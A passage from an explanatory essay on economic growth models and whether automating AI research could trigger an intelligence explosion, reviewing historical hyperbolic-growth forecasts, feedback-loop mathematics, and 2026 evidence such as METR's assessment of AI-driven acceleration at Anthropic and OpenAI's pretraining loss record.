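The exponent is so close to 1 that the formula gives a population of roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until Friday, 13 November 2026, when it becomes infinite. The engineers wrote that their readers' great-great-grandchildren would not starve, because "they will be squeezed to death". The formula's typical error for past populations was only about 7 percent. The engineers calculated that Charlemagne could have used it to predict the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

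The joke had a serious idea behind it. In most species, a larger population means more competition for food, which slows its growth. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that because people can communicate and cooperate, a larger human population might get better at overcoming natural dangers. They had no theory of technology, but their feedback loop was much like Kremer's.

The formula worked well for another generation. In 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday, the population was slightly higher than the formula predicted, according to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* After that, the prediction failed badly. The formula gives 27 billion people for 2020, when there were just under 8 billion. On the predicted date, there were about 8.3 billion, and the United Nations expects the population to peak at a little over 10 billion later this century.

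Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and is now below 1 percent. The engineers had thought it would be extraordinarily difficult to reduce the average family to just above two children. Women had about five children on average in the early 1960s and now have a little over two, and this decline happened mostly without the kind of control the engineers had in mind.

### Why the acceleration stopped

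Kremer's fuller model includes two facts about people that his simple one leaves out. The first is that a population can grow only so fast. If every 1 percent improvement in technology supports 3 percent more people, a population growing by 2.1 percent a year can keep up only while technology improves by less than 0.7 percent a year. When technology improves faster, incomes rise.

Second, richer people eventually have fewer children. At low incomes, more money means better food and fewer deaths, so the population grows faster. At higher incomes, parents give up more pay when they take time off to raise children, and they spend more on each child's education. Economic growth then makes people richer instead of more numerous, so it no longer supplies the loop with new inventors.

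Rich countries still added researchers by sending a growing share of their people into research. But that share can't rise forever, and ideas were getting harder to find. According to Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, output per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. The economist Charles Jones showed in 2022 that a model in which people supply the ideas can predict that living standards stop rising if the population keeps shrinking.

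### A steady climb or a few jumps?

Kremer's model leaves out plagues, wars and lucky inventions, so Roodman added random shocks. He fitted the model to world output since 10,000 BC and simulated thousands of alternative histories. In one, the economy exploded before 3000 BC, and in others it still had not by AD 5000. Half of the simulations that started from the real economy of 2019 reached infinite output by 2047.

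Roodman does not expect infinite output, because new technologies take time to spread and natural resources can run out. When he added depletable resources to a related model without random shocks, the explosion turned into a collapse. He treats the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the economy is unstable and that something in the model must eventually stop applying.

Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 percent of the model's simulations based on earlier data, while growth since 1990 was slower than the model predicted. Its central curve implies growth of more than 8 percent in 2026, but the world economy has recently grown by a little over 3 percent a year. One would expect a model of smooth acceleration with random shocks to make these errors if growth had jumped once, during the Industrial Revolution, and then settled down.

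Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argues that the early data are too poor to show steady acceleration. Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who disagrees with much of the essay, accepted in the comments that even a modest error could change the picture. If there were 255 million people in AD 1 instead of 170 million, the population would have doubled about every 1,700 years before that date and every 2,000 years between then and 1500, so growth would have slowed.

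Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but thinks this may have been a one-time change. There are good reasons for that view. Before then, almost all energy came from plants, as food, fodder or firewood, and organized science contributed little to production. Coal and systematic research removed limits that a larger population would not necessarily have removed. The economic historian Brad DeLong (2013), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, goes further, arguing that the singularity already happened, in the long nineteenth century.

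Christiano still preferred continuous acceleration. A model with three separate growth rates has more numbers to adjust, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. It also fits poorly after 1500, where the data are most reliable. Garfinkel replied that there was no reason to expect tidy exponential growth in the middle of a transition. Both sides agree that growth accelerated after 1500, but the data aren't good enough to settle what happened before then.

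Roodman added, in a comment on Garfinkel's essay, that growth can reach infinity without an r as high as 2, and that his own estimate of r for world output was about 1.55. He also argued that a history of separate jumps isn't necessarily reassuring, because if each jump makes growth a hundred times faster, later jumps could follow within days. He granted that all the jumps might be behind us.

Garfinkel also found that the model itself may not predict acceleration if economists estimate one of its key numbers from recent data. The estimate by Bloom and colleagues for the whole economy implies that each 1 percent improvement in technology reduces research productivity by 3.4 percent. If the same improvement supports only 3 percent more inventors, technology grows slightly more slowly than before. Kremer put the loss at 0.6 percent, well within the range where growth accelerates. His figure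 is so much lower mainly because he assumed that the number of inventors had grown only as fast as the population, about 1 percent a year, while actual research effort grew several times faster. However, the 3.4 percent estimate comes from one country in one century, so it is doubtful that it applies to ancient farmers.

### What sceptics can still say

The simple version of step 2 is hard to defend, because the growth rate of the largest loop rose enormously and feedback between people and ideas is a plausible cause. Sceptics have a better argument from recent history. According to a passage quoted in *Hyperbolic growth*, the world economy has doubled three times since 1965, but its annual growth has fallen from around 6 percent to about 3.5 percent. The passage calls such a long slowdown unprecedented. That is probably too strong, since in Kremer's figures the population grew more than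 fivefold between 1000 BC and AD 1000 without ever growing faster than it had at the beginning. Those figures are unreliable, which also makes any claim about precedent that depends on them unreliable.

Hanson argues that many industries grow much faster than the world economy for a while, but almost all slow down as they become large. He writes that an industry only "very rarely" changes the economy enough to raise its overall growth rate. He doubted UberTool, the imaginary company that improves its tools in secret, for the same reason. Someone who expects AI to cause the next jump in growth has to explain why it differs from electricity, cars and computers, none of which clearly produced one.

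But Hanson also calculated that if the next jump resembled earlier ones, the world economy would double every one to two and a half weeks. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he named machine intelligence as a likely cause. The calculation relies on only three earlier changes of speed, one of them in the evolution of animal brains, so the figure deserves very little weight. Still, sceptics who cite the rarity of jumps as evidence against another one also need to explain why the earlier ones happened.

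A sceptic who concludes from this record that AI will not cause an explosion has to assume either that the earlier acceleration had causes that can't recur or that AI will leave some essential part of the loop to people. Slow growth since the 1960s does not establish either assumption, because richer societies could not simply turn their wealth into more people to do research.

### When output can buy researchers

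Proponents argue that with AI, higher output would again pay for more researchers, as it did when better harvests fed more people. A person takes twenty years or more to raise and educate, and rich parents do not have more children. But a company can buy computers within months and run more copies of an AI researcher as soon as it can afford them, so the number of researchers could grow much faster than 2 percent a year.

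Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* finds that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth once machines can replace workers. Explosive growth here means more than 30 percent a year, which would double the world economy in under three years.

A small change to Kremer's arithmetic shows what this requires. In his model, 1 percent better technology supported 3 percent more people because a third of production depended on land, which nobody could make more of. The general rule is:

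growth in people or machines for each 1% improvement in technology = 1% ÷ share of production that depends on fixed inputs

If machines did all the work, and land and other fixed inputs accounted for a tenth of production, each 1 percent improvement in technology would eventually support 10 percent more machines. Growth would accelerate, because that is far more than the 3.4 percent needed to make up for new ideas getting harder to find. In today's rich countries, labour alone receives roughly 60 percent of income, and the number of workers hardly responds to better technology, so each 1 percent improvement supports less than 1.7 percent more machines, which is too little. On these figures, growth accelerates only if AI brings the share of fixed inputs, including work that only people can do, below about 29 percent.

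The calculation is crude. It assumes that twice as many machine researchers have twice as many ideas, that a constant share of output goes into research, and that tasks needing people account for a constant share of production. If factories become plentiful and a few tasks still need people, those tasks may become more expensive and their share may grow. Services such as education took up more of family budgets in the same way when manufactured goods became cheap. In recent work with Christopher Tonetti, Charles Jones found that automation should make growth accelerate, but only slowly, because the tasks that people still do limit total output.

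The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that such forecasts depend on a knife-edge, because growth fades if r is slightly below 1 and goes to infinity if it is slightly above. The objection is fair when machines multiply without improving. But if research also improves the machines, technology can make up for a shortfall, and growth can accelerate over a wide range of values, such as every fixed share below 29 percent in the calculation above. The foundation is right that the forecasts depend heavily on numbers that nobody has been able to measure in an economy run by AI.

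In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for explosive growth and concluded that it was plausible if AI could replace most human labour, but that high confidence was not justified. Their main doubts included regulation and physical bottlenecks. Anyone who expects an explosion has to assume that AI can do nearly all the work of research and production, including the experiments, and that companies can build enough computers, power plants and factories for it. A separate question is whether better software alone could speed up AI research before any of those factories exist.

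World output would be a late sign of any of this. Hanson notes that farming populations grew for several thousand years before they dominated the economy, and that the number of scientific journals was already doubling every 15 years in 1750, when world output took about a century to double. Suppose an automated sector makes up 0.1 percent of the world economy and doubles every year. In its first year it would add only 0.1 percentage points to world growth, too little to notice. In less than seven years it would reach about a tenth of the size of today's economy, and one more doubling would add as much output as the whole world now adds in three years. Slow world growth is therefore weak evidence that no such sector exists, though most sectors that start out growing this fast slow down long before they get that large.

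## Taking humans out of the research loop

If an AI company's research is done by its AI, making the software twice as efficient gives the company twice as many researchers on the computers it already owns. Proponents of an intelligence explosion say that earlier loops of tools building better tools lacked this feedback, because people did some of the research in all of them and did not think faster as their tools improved. Whether a loop without people would produce an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly the research gets harder and what other delays remain.

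### Researchers who run on their own chips

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagined that chip engineers were "uploads", human minds copied into software, and that they ran on the chips they designed. Everyone else ran on the same chips and had equally fast robots, so experiments, factories and customers kept up. He said this was not "the tiniest bit realistic", but he wanted to see what would happen if researchers sped up along with their product.

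For decades chips had got faster exponentially, which he wrote as speed = e^t. The same record fits the idea that speed grows exponentially with the time researchers spend *thinking*, because a calendar year has always contained about the same amount of human thought. The two ideas give different predictions once the researchers speed up. If y is the total time they have spent thinking, the speed of their chips is e^y, and this is also how fast they add to y:

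dy/dt = e^y

The solution is y = −ln(C − t), which reaches infinity at the finite time C. If chips double in speed with every 18 months of thought, C comes 26 months after the start. The engineers run at twice their original speed after 13 months, four times after 19.5 months and eight times after about 23. If they moved to new chips only after each full doubling, the doublings would take 18 months, 9 months, 4.5 months and so on, which adds up to 36 months.

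This loop easily passes the drop-in test, which Yudkowsky guessed Intel's human engineers would fail. If the uploads were given chips from six doublings in the future, their whole economy would grow 64 times faster.

He also allowed for obstacles, such as chips that stop improving until researchers have put in ten more years of work. If the researchers were already running 1,000 times faster than people, the pause would last less than four days in the outside world. But that is true only if everything the researchers need speeds up with them, and a week-long chemical reaction would not.

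Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, had already published a similar model in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that the pace of this decline was proportional to the number of computer scientists, human or artificial. Once there were as many artificial scientists as human ones, the cost would halve every two years. The same money would then buy more artificial scientists, who would make computing cheaper still.

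The date at which Solomonoff's equations reach infinity depends surprisingly little on spending. If the first year's budget could buy enough machines to match the whole human community, the equations reach infinity after 4.6 years. That takes 11.1 years with a tenth of the budget and 21.5 years with a hundredth. Solomonoff expected the equations to fail before then, but thought that the scientific community could well grow at least 100-fold in the 11-year case. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord retells the idea with simpler numbers. Successive doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, reaching infinity after four years.

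In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Hanson objected that the model was "extremely stark" and left out the usual items in even the simplest standard growth models. Yudkowsky granted that if returns were poor enough, closing the loop could slow progress.

Hanson did not list the missing items, but the most important is surely that improvements get harder to find. Yudkowsky and Solomonoff both assumed that the same amount of research always brings the same percentage improvement. But in the chip industry, the improvement per researcher fell 18-fold in about four decades.

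### One slow stage

A single human stage can hold back a loop. Suppose each cycle doubles the speed of computers, and the first cycle takes 18 months, 12 for human work and 6 for computing. The computing time then halves with each cycle, but the human work always takes 12 months. The table compares this loop with two in which machines do everything, one with no minimum cycle time and one in which each cycle takes at least a month.

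| Cycle | Months with a human stage | Months without people | Months without people, one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 15 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 12.75 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 12.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 12.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 10 | 12.01 | 0.04 (about a day) | 1 |
| All ten | 132 | 36 | 40 |

The human stage makes each cycle last at least 12 months, so progress can speed up by at most 50 percent. By the fifth cycle, people account for 97 percent of the time, and faster computers barely shorten the cycle. Without people, computers become 1,000 times faster in three years instead of eleven.

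The human stage also hides how strong the rest of the loop is. Someone who saw only the first column would conclude that the feedback was weak, and could not tell how the machines would do on their own. This is a serious problem for the argument from precedent, because most of its examples look like the first column.

The one-month minimum prevents computing speed from becoming infinite, but it adds only four months over ten cycles. After that, speed doubles every month, a 4,096-fold gain each year.

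Ord shows that a loop can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If each cycle took 18 months divided by its number in the sequence, giving 18, 9, 6 and 4.5 months for the first four, the total time would still grow without limit. If the 18 months were divided by the square of that number, giving 18, 4.5, 2 and 1.1 months, infinitely many cycles would take about 30 months in total. Capability would then become infinite even if each cycle added the same small amount.

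Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI might improve the instructions and tools around a model in seconds, but those are a small part of what makes a model good. Designing a better way to train models takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. He finds it plausible that progress would start out exponential and accelerate as machines took over and shortened the cycle. Once the cycle could not get any shorter, progress would settle into a much faster exponential and eventually level off.

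He stresses that progress could be dangerous without becoming infinite. If AI made research ten times faster, the world would get a decade of progress every year, and people would have a tenth of the time to make each new system safe or adapt to it.

### Research that gets harder

Economists have a standard way to include the growing difficulty of research. Charles Jones proposed this equation in 1995:

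rate of improvement = constant × researchers^λ × level^(1 − β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures the returns to more researchers. When λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. λ is lower if researchers get in one another's way or duplicate work. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of people, r is still 1 − β, so growth fades if ideas get even slightly harder to find.

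Now suppose that AI does the research on a fixed number of computers, and that "level" means how efficiently the software runs. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so the number of researchers is proportional to the level:

rate of improvement = constant × level^λ × level^(1 − β) = constant × level^(1 + λ − β)

Taking people out of the loop therefore raises r by λ, and growth runs away only if λ is greater than β.

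Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with AI researchers who each write one paper a month. One AI takes two months to write the two papers needed to double the software's efficiency, and the same computers can then run two AIs. The next doubling takes three papers, which two AIs write in a month and a half. The one after that takes four and a half papers, which four AIs write in just over a month. If this pattern continued, efficiency would become infinite after eight months. A single human researcher would need 2, 3 and then 4.5 months for the same three doublings, and each later doubling would take longer still.

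If each doubling instead takes three times as many papers as the last, the AIs also need 2, 3 and 4.5 months for successive doublings. Progress slows even without the human, because the work triples each time while the workforce only doubles. It would speed up only if the work less than doubled each time.

### What the estimates imply

λ and β are hard to measure separately, but only their ratio matters for whether growth runs away. If a technology and the research effort behind it have both grown steadily, λ ÷ β is the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of the effort. For chips, that is 35 percent a year divided by 7 percent, or 5. Many papers on AI call this ratio r. It is above 1 exactly when the returns exponent would be above 1 with AI doing the research, but the two numbers are otherwise different.

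In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) makes a new estimate for AI software and lists several earlier ones. The table adds the figures for chips and the whole US economy, and converts each ratio into a returns exponent, assuming λ is 1.

| Technology | λ ÷ β | r with a fixed number of people | r with AI researchers | Time for each doubling with AI researchers |
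|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 5 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 43% less than the last |
| Language models | 1.89 | 0.47 | 1.47 | 28% less |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.21 | 1.21 | 13% less |
| AI software, Tadepalli's estimate | 1.07 | 0.07 | 1.07 | 4% less |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 15% more |
| US economy | 0.29 | −2.4 | −1.4 | 5 times as long |

With a fixed number of people, r is below 1 in every row. Proponents and sceptics should therefore both expect that none of these technologies would have exploded in the past, so the fact that none did favours neither side. With AI researchers, r rises above 1 for four of the six. The last row assumes that the number of computers doing research is fixed. In that case, AI researchers who improve only as fast as technology in general would fall far short of offsetting the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

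The estimates for software are very uncertain, ranging from 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, and 0.45 to 2.52 for Tadepalli's figure. Most of these studies measured effort by the number of human researchers, and they covered periods when computing power was growing fast, so some of the progress in software may have come from better hardware.

Forethought's best guess for AI software was a ratio between 1 and 4. It raised the measured figures because entirely new abilities and improvements made after a model's main training might each as much as double them. These adjustments are reasonable but largely guesswork. Forethought then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed amount of computing power. Even an organization that takes an explosion very seriously therefore could not say whether AI is above or below the threshold for one.

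Crossing the line would not always make progress accelerate quickly either. With Tadepalli's ratio of 1.07, software would have to become about 40,000 times more efficient before its growth rate doubled, compared with a little over four times with the figure for language models. Just below the line, progress could still be very fast for a while. Forethought calculates that with a ratio of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes a month, software would improve about 30-fold in under a year.

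λ may also differ between AI and human researchers. Copies of one model tend to have the same ideas, which would lower λ. But a better AI could think faster instead of running as more copies, and Yudkowsky points out that ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years. Solomonoff thought that a machine's output would grow faster than its size because all its parts could share what they know in full detail, while human scientists have to talk to each other. If he is right, λ could be above 1. The historical data can't settle this because they come from human researchers.

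### When people still do some of the work

In recent versions of the proponents' reply, people can leave the research loop gradually. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, accepts that earlier technologies also had feedback loops, such as chips that run better tools for designing chips. It says the difference may be how much of the work AI does. As AI takes over more tasks, each improvement in software speeds up a larger part of the research. Once AI does all of it, by the paper's calculation, even today's rate of efficiency gains would expand the automated workforce 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

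As long as people have to do some tasks, those tasks limit how fast research can go, as in Binder's automated economy. If people still did a tenth of the work, research could go at most ten times faster. For research to keep accelerating, AI has to keep reducing the human share.

Tadepalli models this by separating *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from *efficiency*, the amount of work it gets out of each computer. Simpler models treat enough weak researchers as equal to one strong one, which implies that some number of first-year students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion needs both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans eventually hold up the research. If only capability improves, a fixed number of computers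 has to cover more tasks, and the workforce does not grow.

On Tadepalli's scale, capability and efficiency must each score above 1 for an explosion to occur. The estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle. Both scores were above 1 in 49 percent of simulations that varied the uncertain numbers. Tadepalli warns that the 49 percent figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the simulated ranges were chosen to span the published evidence.

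The figure for capability is probably less reliable than it looks. It is based on the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. From 96 timed tasks, mostly in software, Tadepalli estimates that each time this length doubles, AI can take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. The estimate depends on long tasks being the hard ones. If an AI could program for weeks but was still bad at choosing which question to study, the human share would shrink much more slowly.

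In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) derives a similar threshold for loops that still include people. The paper divides how much a better AI raises the productivity of later research by how much harder that research has become. If the ratio is above 1, the effect of a small improvement grows from one cycle to the next. With a ratio of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the effect would grow by at most half every six months, no matter how many researchers a company added. To go faster, the company would have to shorten the cycle or get more out of each improvement.

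Burtsev also shows that several companies can cross the threshold together when none would alone. Suppose a company's own improvements give it a ratio of 0.6, and what it learns from a similar rival adds 0.5. Neither company could sustain an acceleration by itself, but together they have a ratio of 1.1. Hanson's view that progress depends on a large community is therefore compatible with acceleration, though if he is right, a lone AI is less likely to get far ahead of everyone else.

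### Experiments, training and data

AI researchers have to test their ideas, usually by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of its models and the rest went into experiments. If a company suddenly had a million automated researchers, it would not have a million times as much computing power for their experiments.

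How much this matters depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, as Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* If it can, an explosion still requires λ to be greater than β. If instead each idea takes a certain amount of computing to test, extra researchers soon end up waiting for computing power. Software alone could then cause an explosion only if β were below zero, meaning that ideas get easier to find. But then a fixed number of human researchers could also cause one, and Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

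In an intermediate case, thinking can partly replace experiments, and only part of λ counts. For language models, β is estimated at 0.53 if λ is 1. If half of the returns to research depended on computing power for experiments, taking people out of the loop would add only 0.5 to r, bringing it to 0.97 instead of 1.47, and progress would slowly fade.

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure how well researchers and computing power can replace each other, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. More efficient software lets the same computers run more experiments. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But Chan and colleagues point out that small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models.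 If experiments have to grow in proportion to those models, the available data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion.

Some software improvements also work only with more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better training methods add nothing until a company has enough computers to use them. In that case, software that had improved quickly while computing power was growing would stall if computing power stopped growing, even with unlimited AI researchers.

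AI may also speed up only some kinds of research. Suppose a model's cost comes equally from two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would fall by only half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven progress to cause "growth spurts", in which research accelerates for a while and then slows down until AI can help with the remaining problems. A company in a growth spurt could easily mistake it for the start of an intelligence explosion.

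Training takes time even when there are enough computers. Chan and colleagues put the longest training runs at three months or more, which allows at most four new generations a year. If each generation were twice as good as the last, AI would improve 16-fold in a year, and if each were ten times as good, 10,000-fold. Companies could also use some of their efficiency gains to finish training sooner. Forethought gives the example of a 30-fold gain, which could cut training time to a third and still leave a tenfold gain for building a more powerful model. Or companies could keep improving a model they have already trained, though nobody knows how much better that can make it.

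AI also needs data to learn from. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the amount of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can produce their own data by attempting problems and checking the answers. AI research shares some of this advantage because an AI can change a program, run it and see whether the change helped. In biology, a model may have to wait weeks for cells to grow or years for a drug trial to finish. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI is more likely to accelerate first in fields where it can check its own work quickly, while progress in other fields stays much slower.

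## AI companies that use AI to build AI

AI research is one of the fields in which AI can check its own work quickly, and AI companies now use their models for much of this research. People did part of the work in every earlier case of tools building better tools, but their share of AI research is shrinking fast. AI research is therefore the first real chance to see whether progress speeds up as people leave the process.

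### How much of the work AI does

The early gains were small. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, its system for rewriting code, had made one calculation used to train Gemini, its main language model, 23 percent faster. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so it was helping to train its own successor. But the change cut Gemini's training time by only 1 percent. On those figures, the calculation took up about 5 percent of training time, so eliminating it entirely would have saved no more than that. DeepMind called the gains moderate and said that each round of improvement took months.

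A year later, AI wrote most of the code at the leading companies. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80 percent of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. Anthropic put the share above 90 percent for September in a securities filing that Infobae described in October.

Each engineer also produced about 8 times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 and, according to the filing, over 45 times as much in the third. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality. Code per engineer rose more than fivefold between the second and third quarters, but engineers surely did not get five times as much done.

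Claude succeeded 76 percent of the time on Anthropic's hardest and vaguest coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, according to Tom's Hardware. In another test, each new model has to speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This doesn't mean that training became 52 times cheaper. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, code that already runs at half of its maximum efficiency can only double in speed, and engineers have usually worked hard to optimize the code that a company relies on.

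The most direct measure is the share of research that AI leads. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. Leading means that Claude completes the task by itself and people supervise only at a high level. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, which may rate work by similar models too highly.

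If Claude had done that 26 percent instantly and people had done everything else at their old speed, research would have gone about 1.35 times as fast. The effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead. It could be smaller if Claude spent much of its time on extra experiments that nobody would otherwise have thought worth running, because these would raise its share of the work without saving anyone time.

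OpenAI has published less about who does the work. In July 2026 it said that the share of its research computing spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but it didn't give the share itself. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

### Has progress sped up?

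The most thorough outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks on the assessment. It held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a figure close to 1.3 or 3 times.

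The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into a single score. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its rivals do.

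Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in more than one way.

In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) therefore considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agrees that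 the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

### A break in OpenAI's record

OpenAI published a different kind of evidence in November. Companies first train a language model to predict text, and its average prediction error is called the loss. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies should use the loss to compare their progress and set common safety standards. Pachocki released OpenAI's results for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's code.

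Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these results for METR. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The usual scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and training, would suggest a slowdown.

Ordinary causes could explain even a sevenfold change. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI may therefore have fixed its training problems, applied two years of human research at once, and then used the computing power it had built up in the meantime. If so, the loss should fall more slowly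 again once the company has caught up.

The loss also covers only part of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and published the company's loss curve in reply to Pachocki. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that broader measures of capability, including the ECI, show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's tentative explanation for this difference is that models vary in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

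The record is good evidence that something important changed in how OpenAI trains its models. It is much weaker evidence that AI was responsible, because the loss would have fallen the same way whether people or AI had the ideas.

### AI, computing power and staff

AI companies were growing very fast before AI did much of their research. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the companies' staff doubled or tripled every year and that the world's supply of AI chips grew 3.3-fold a year. The earlier pace of progress depended on that growth. Anyone who credits AI with a faster pace has to show that staff and computing power did not also start growing faster.

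METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR guesses AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the speedup on a logarithmic scale, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8).

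Training is only one use of computing power, however. Researchers also need it for experiments, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gives AI credit for work done by extra computing power. Tadepalli uses a simple model in which

progress = constant × labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If AI makes researchers 3.5 times as productive and nothing else changes, progress doubles. Progress also doubles if AI makes them only twice as productive and the company gives them twice as much computing power for experiments. In that case, AI contributes 55 percent of the gain and computing power 45 percent. If METR's 80 percent divides in the same way, AI's own share is 44 percent, and AI alone makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Tadepalli puts the share below half and says that this doesn't depend on the exact equation.

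Tadepalli's way of counting is the right one for judging whether an acceleration is self-sustaining, because such an acceleration has to continue without any growth in outside inputs. If the question is how fast Anthropic will advance, it is fair to argue that AI also deserves some credit for the company's added computing power, since a company buys more of it because AI has made its researchers more productive.

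### The 15 percent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues used figures like these to estimate how strong the loop would have to be. They assume that software efficiency and research effort (people, experiments and AI combined) have both roughly tripled each year. In the long run, 1 percent more research effort therefore raises software efficiency by about 1 percent. They also find that a 1 percent gain in software efficiency raises a model's ECI score by about 0.065 points, so gaining one point takes about 15 percent more research effort.

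The loop can sustain itself if each one-point gain in a model's score makes research productive enough to produce the next gain. This requires research to become at least 15 percent more productive with each point. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to it made research at least 15 percent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain starting from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet. Between the two releases, Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that the company's models had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, well below the 15 percent threshold, which would have required a gain of more than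 ninefold.

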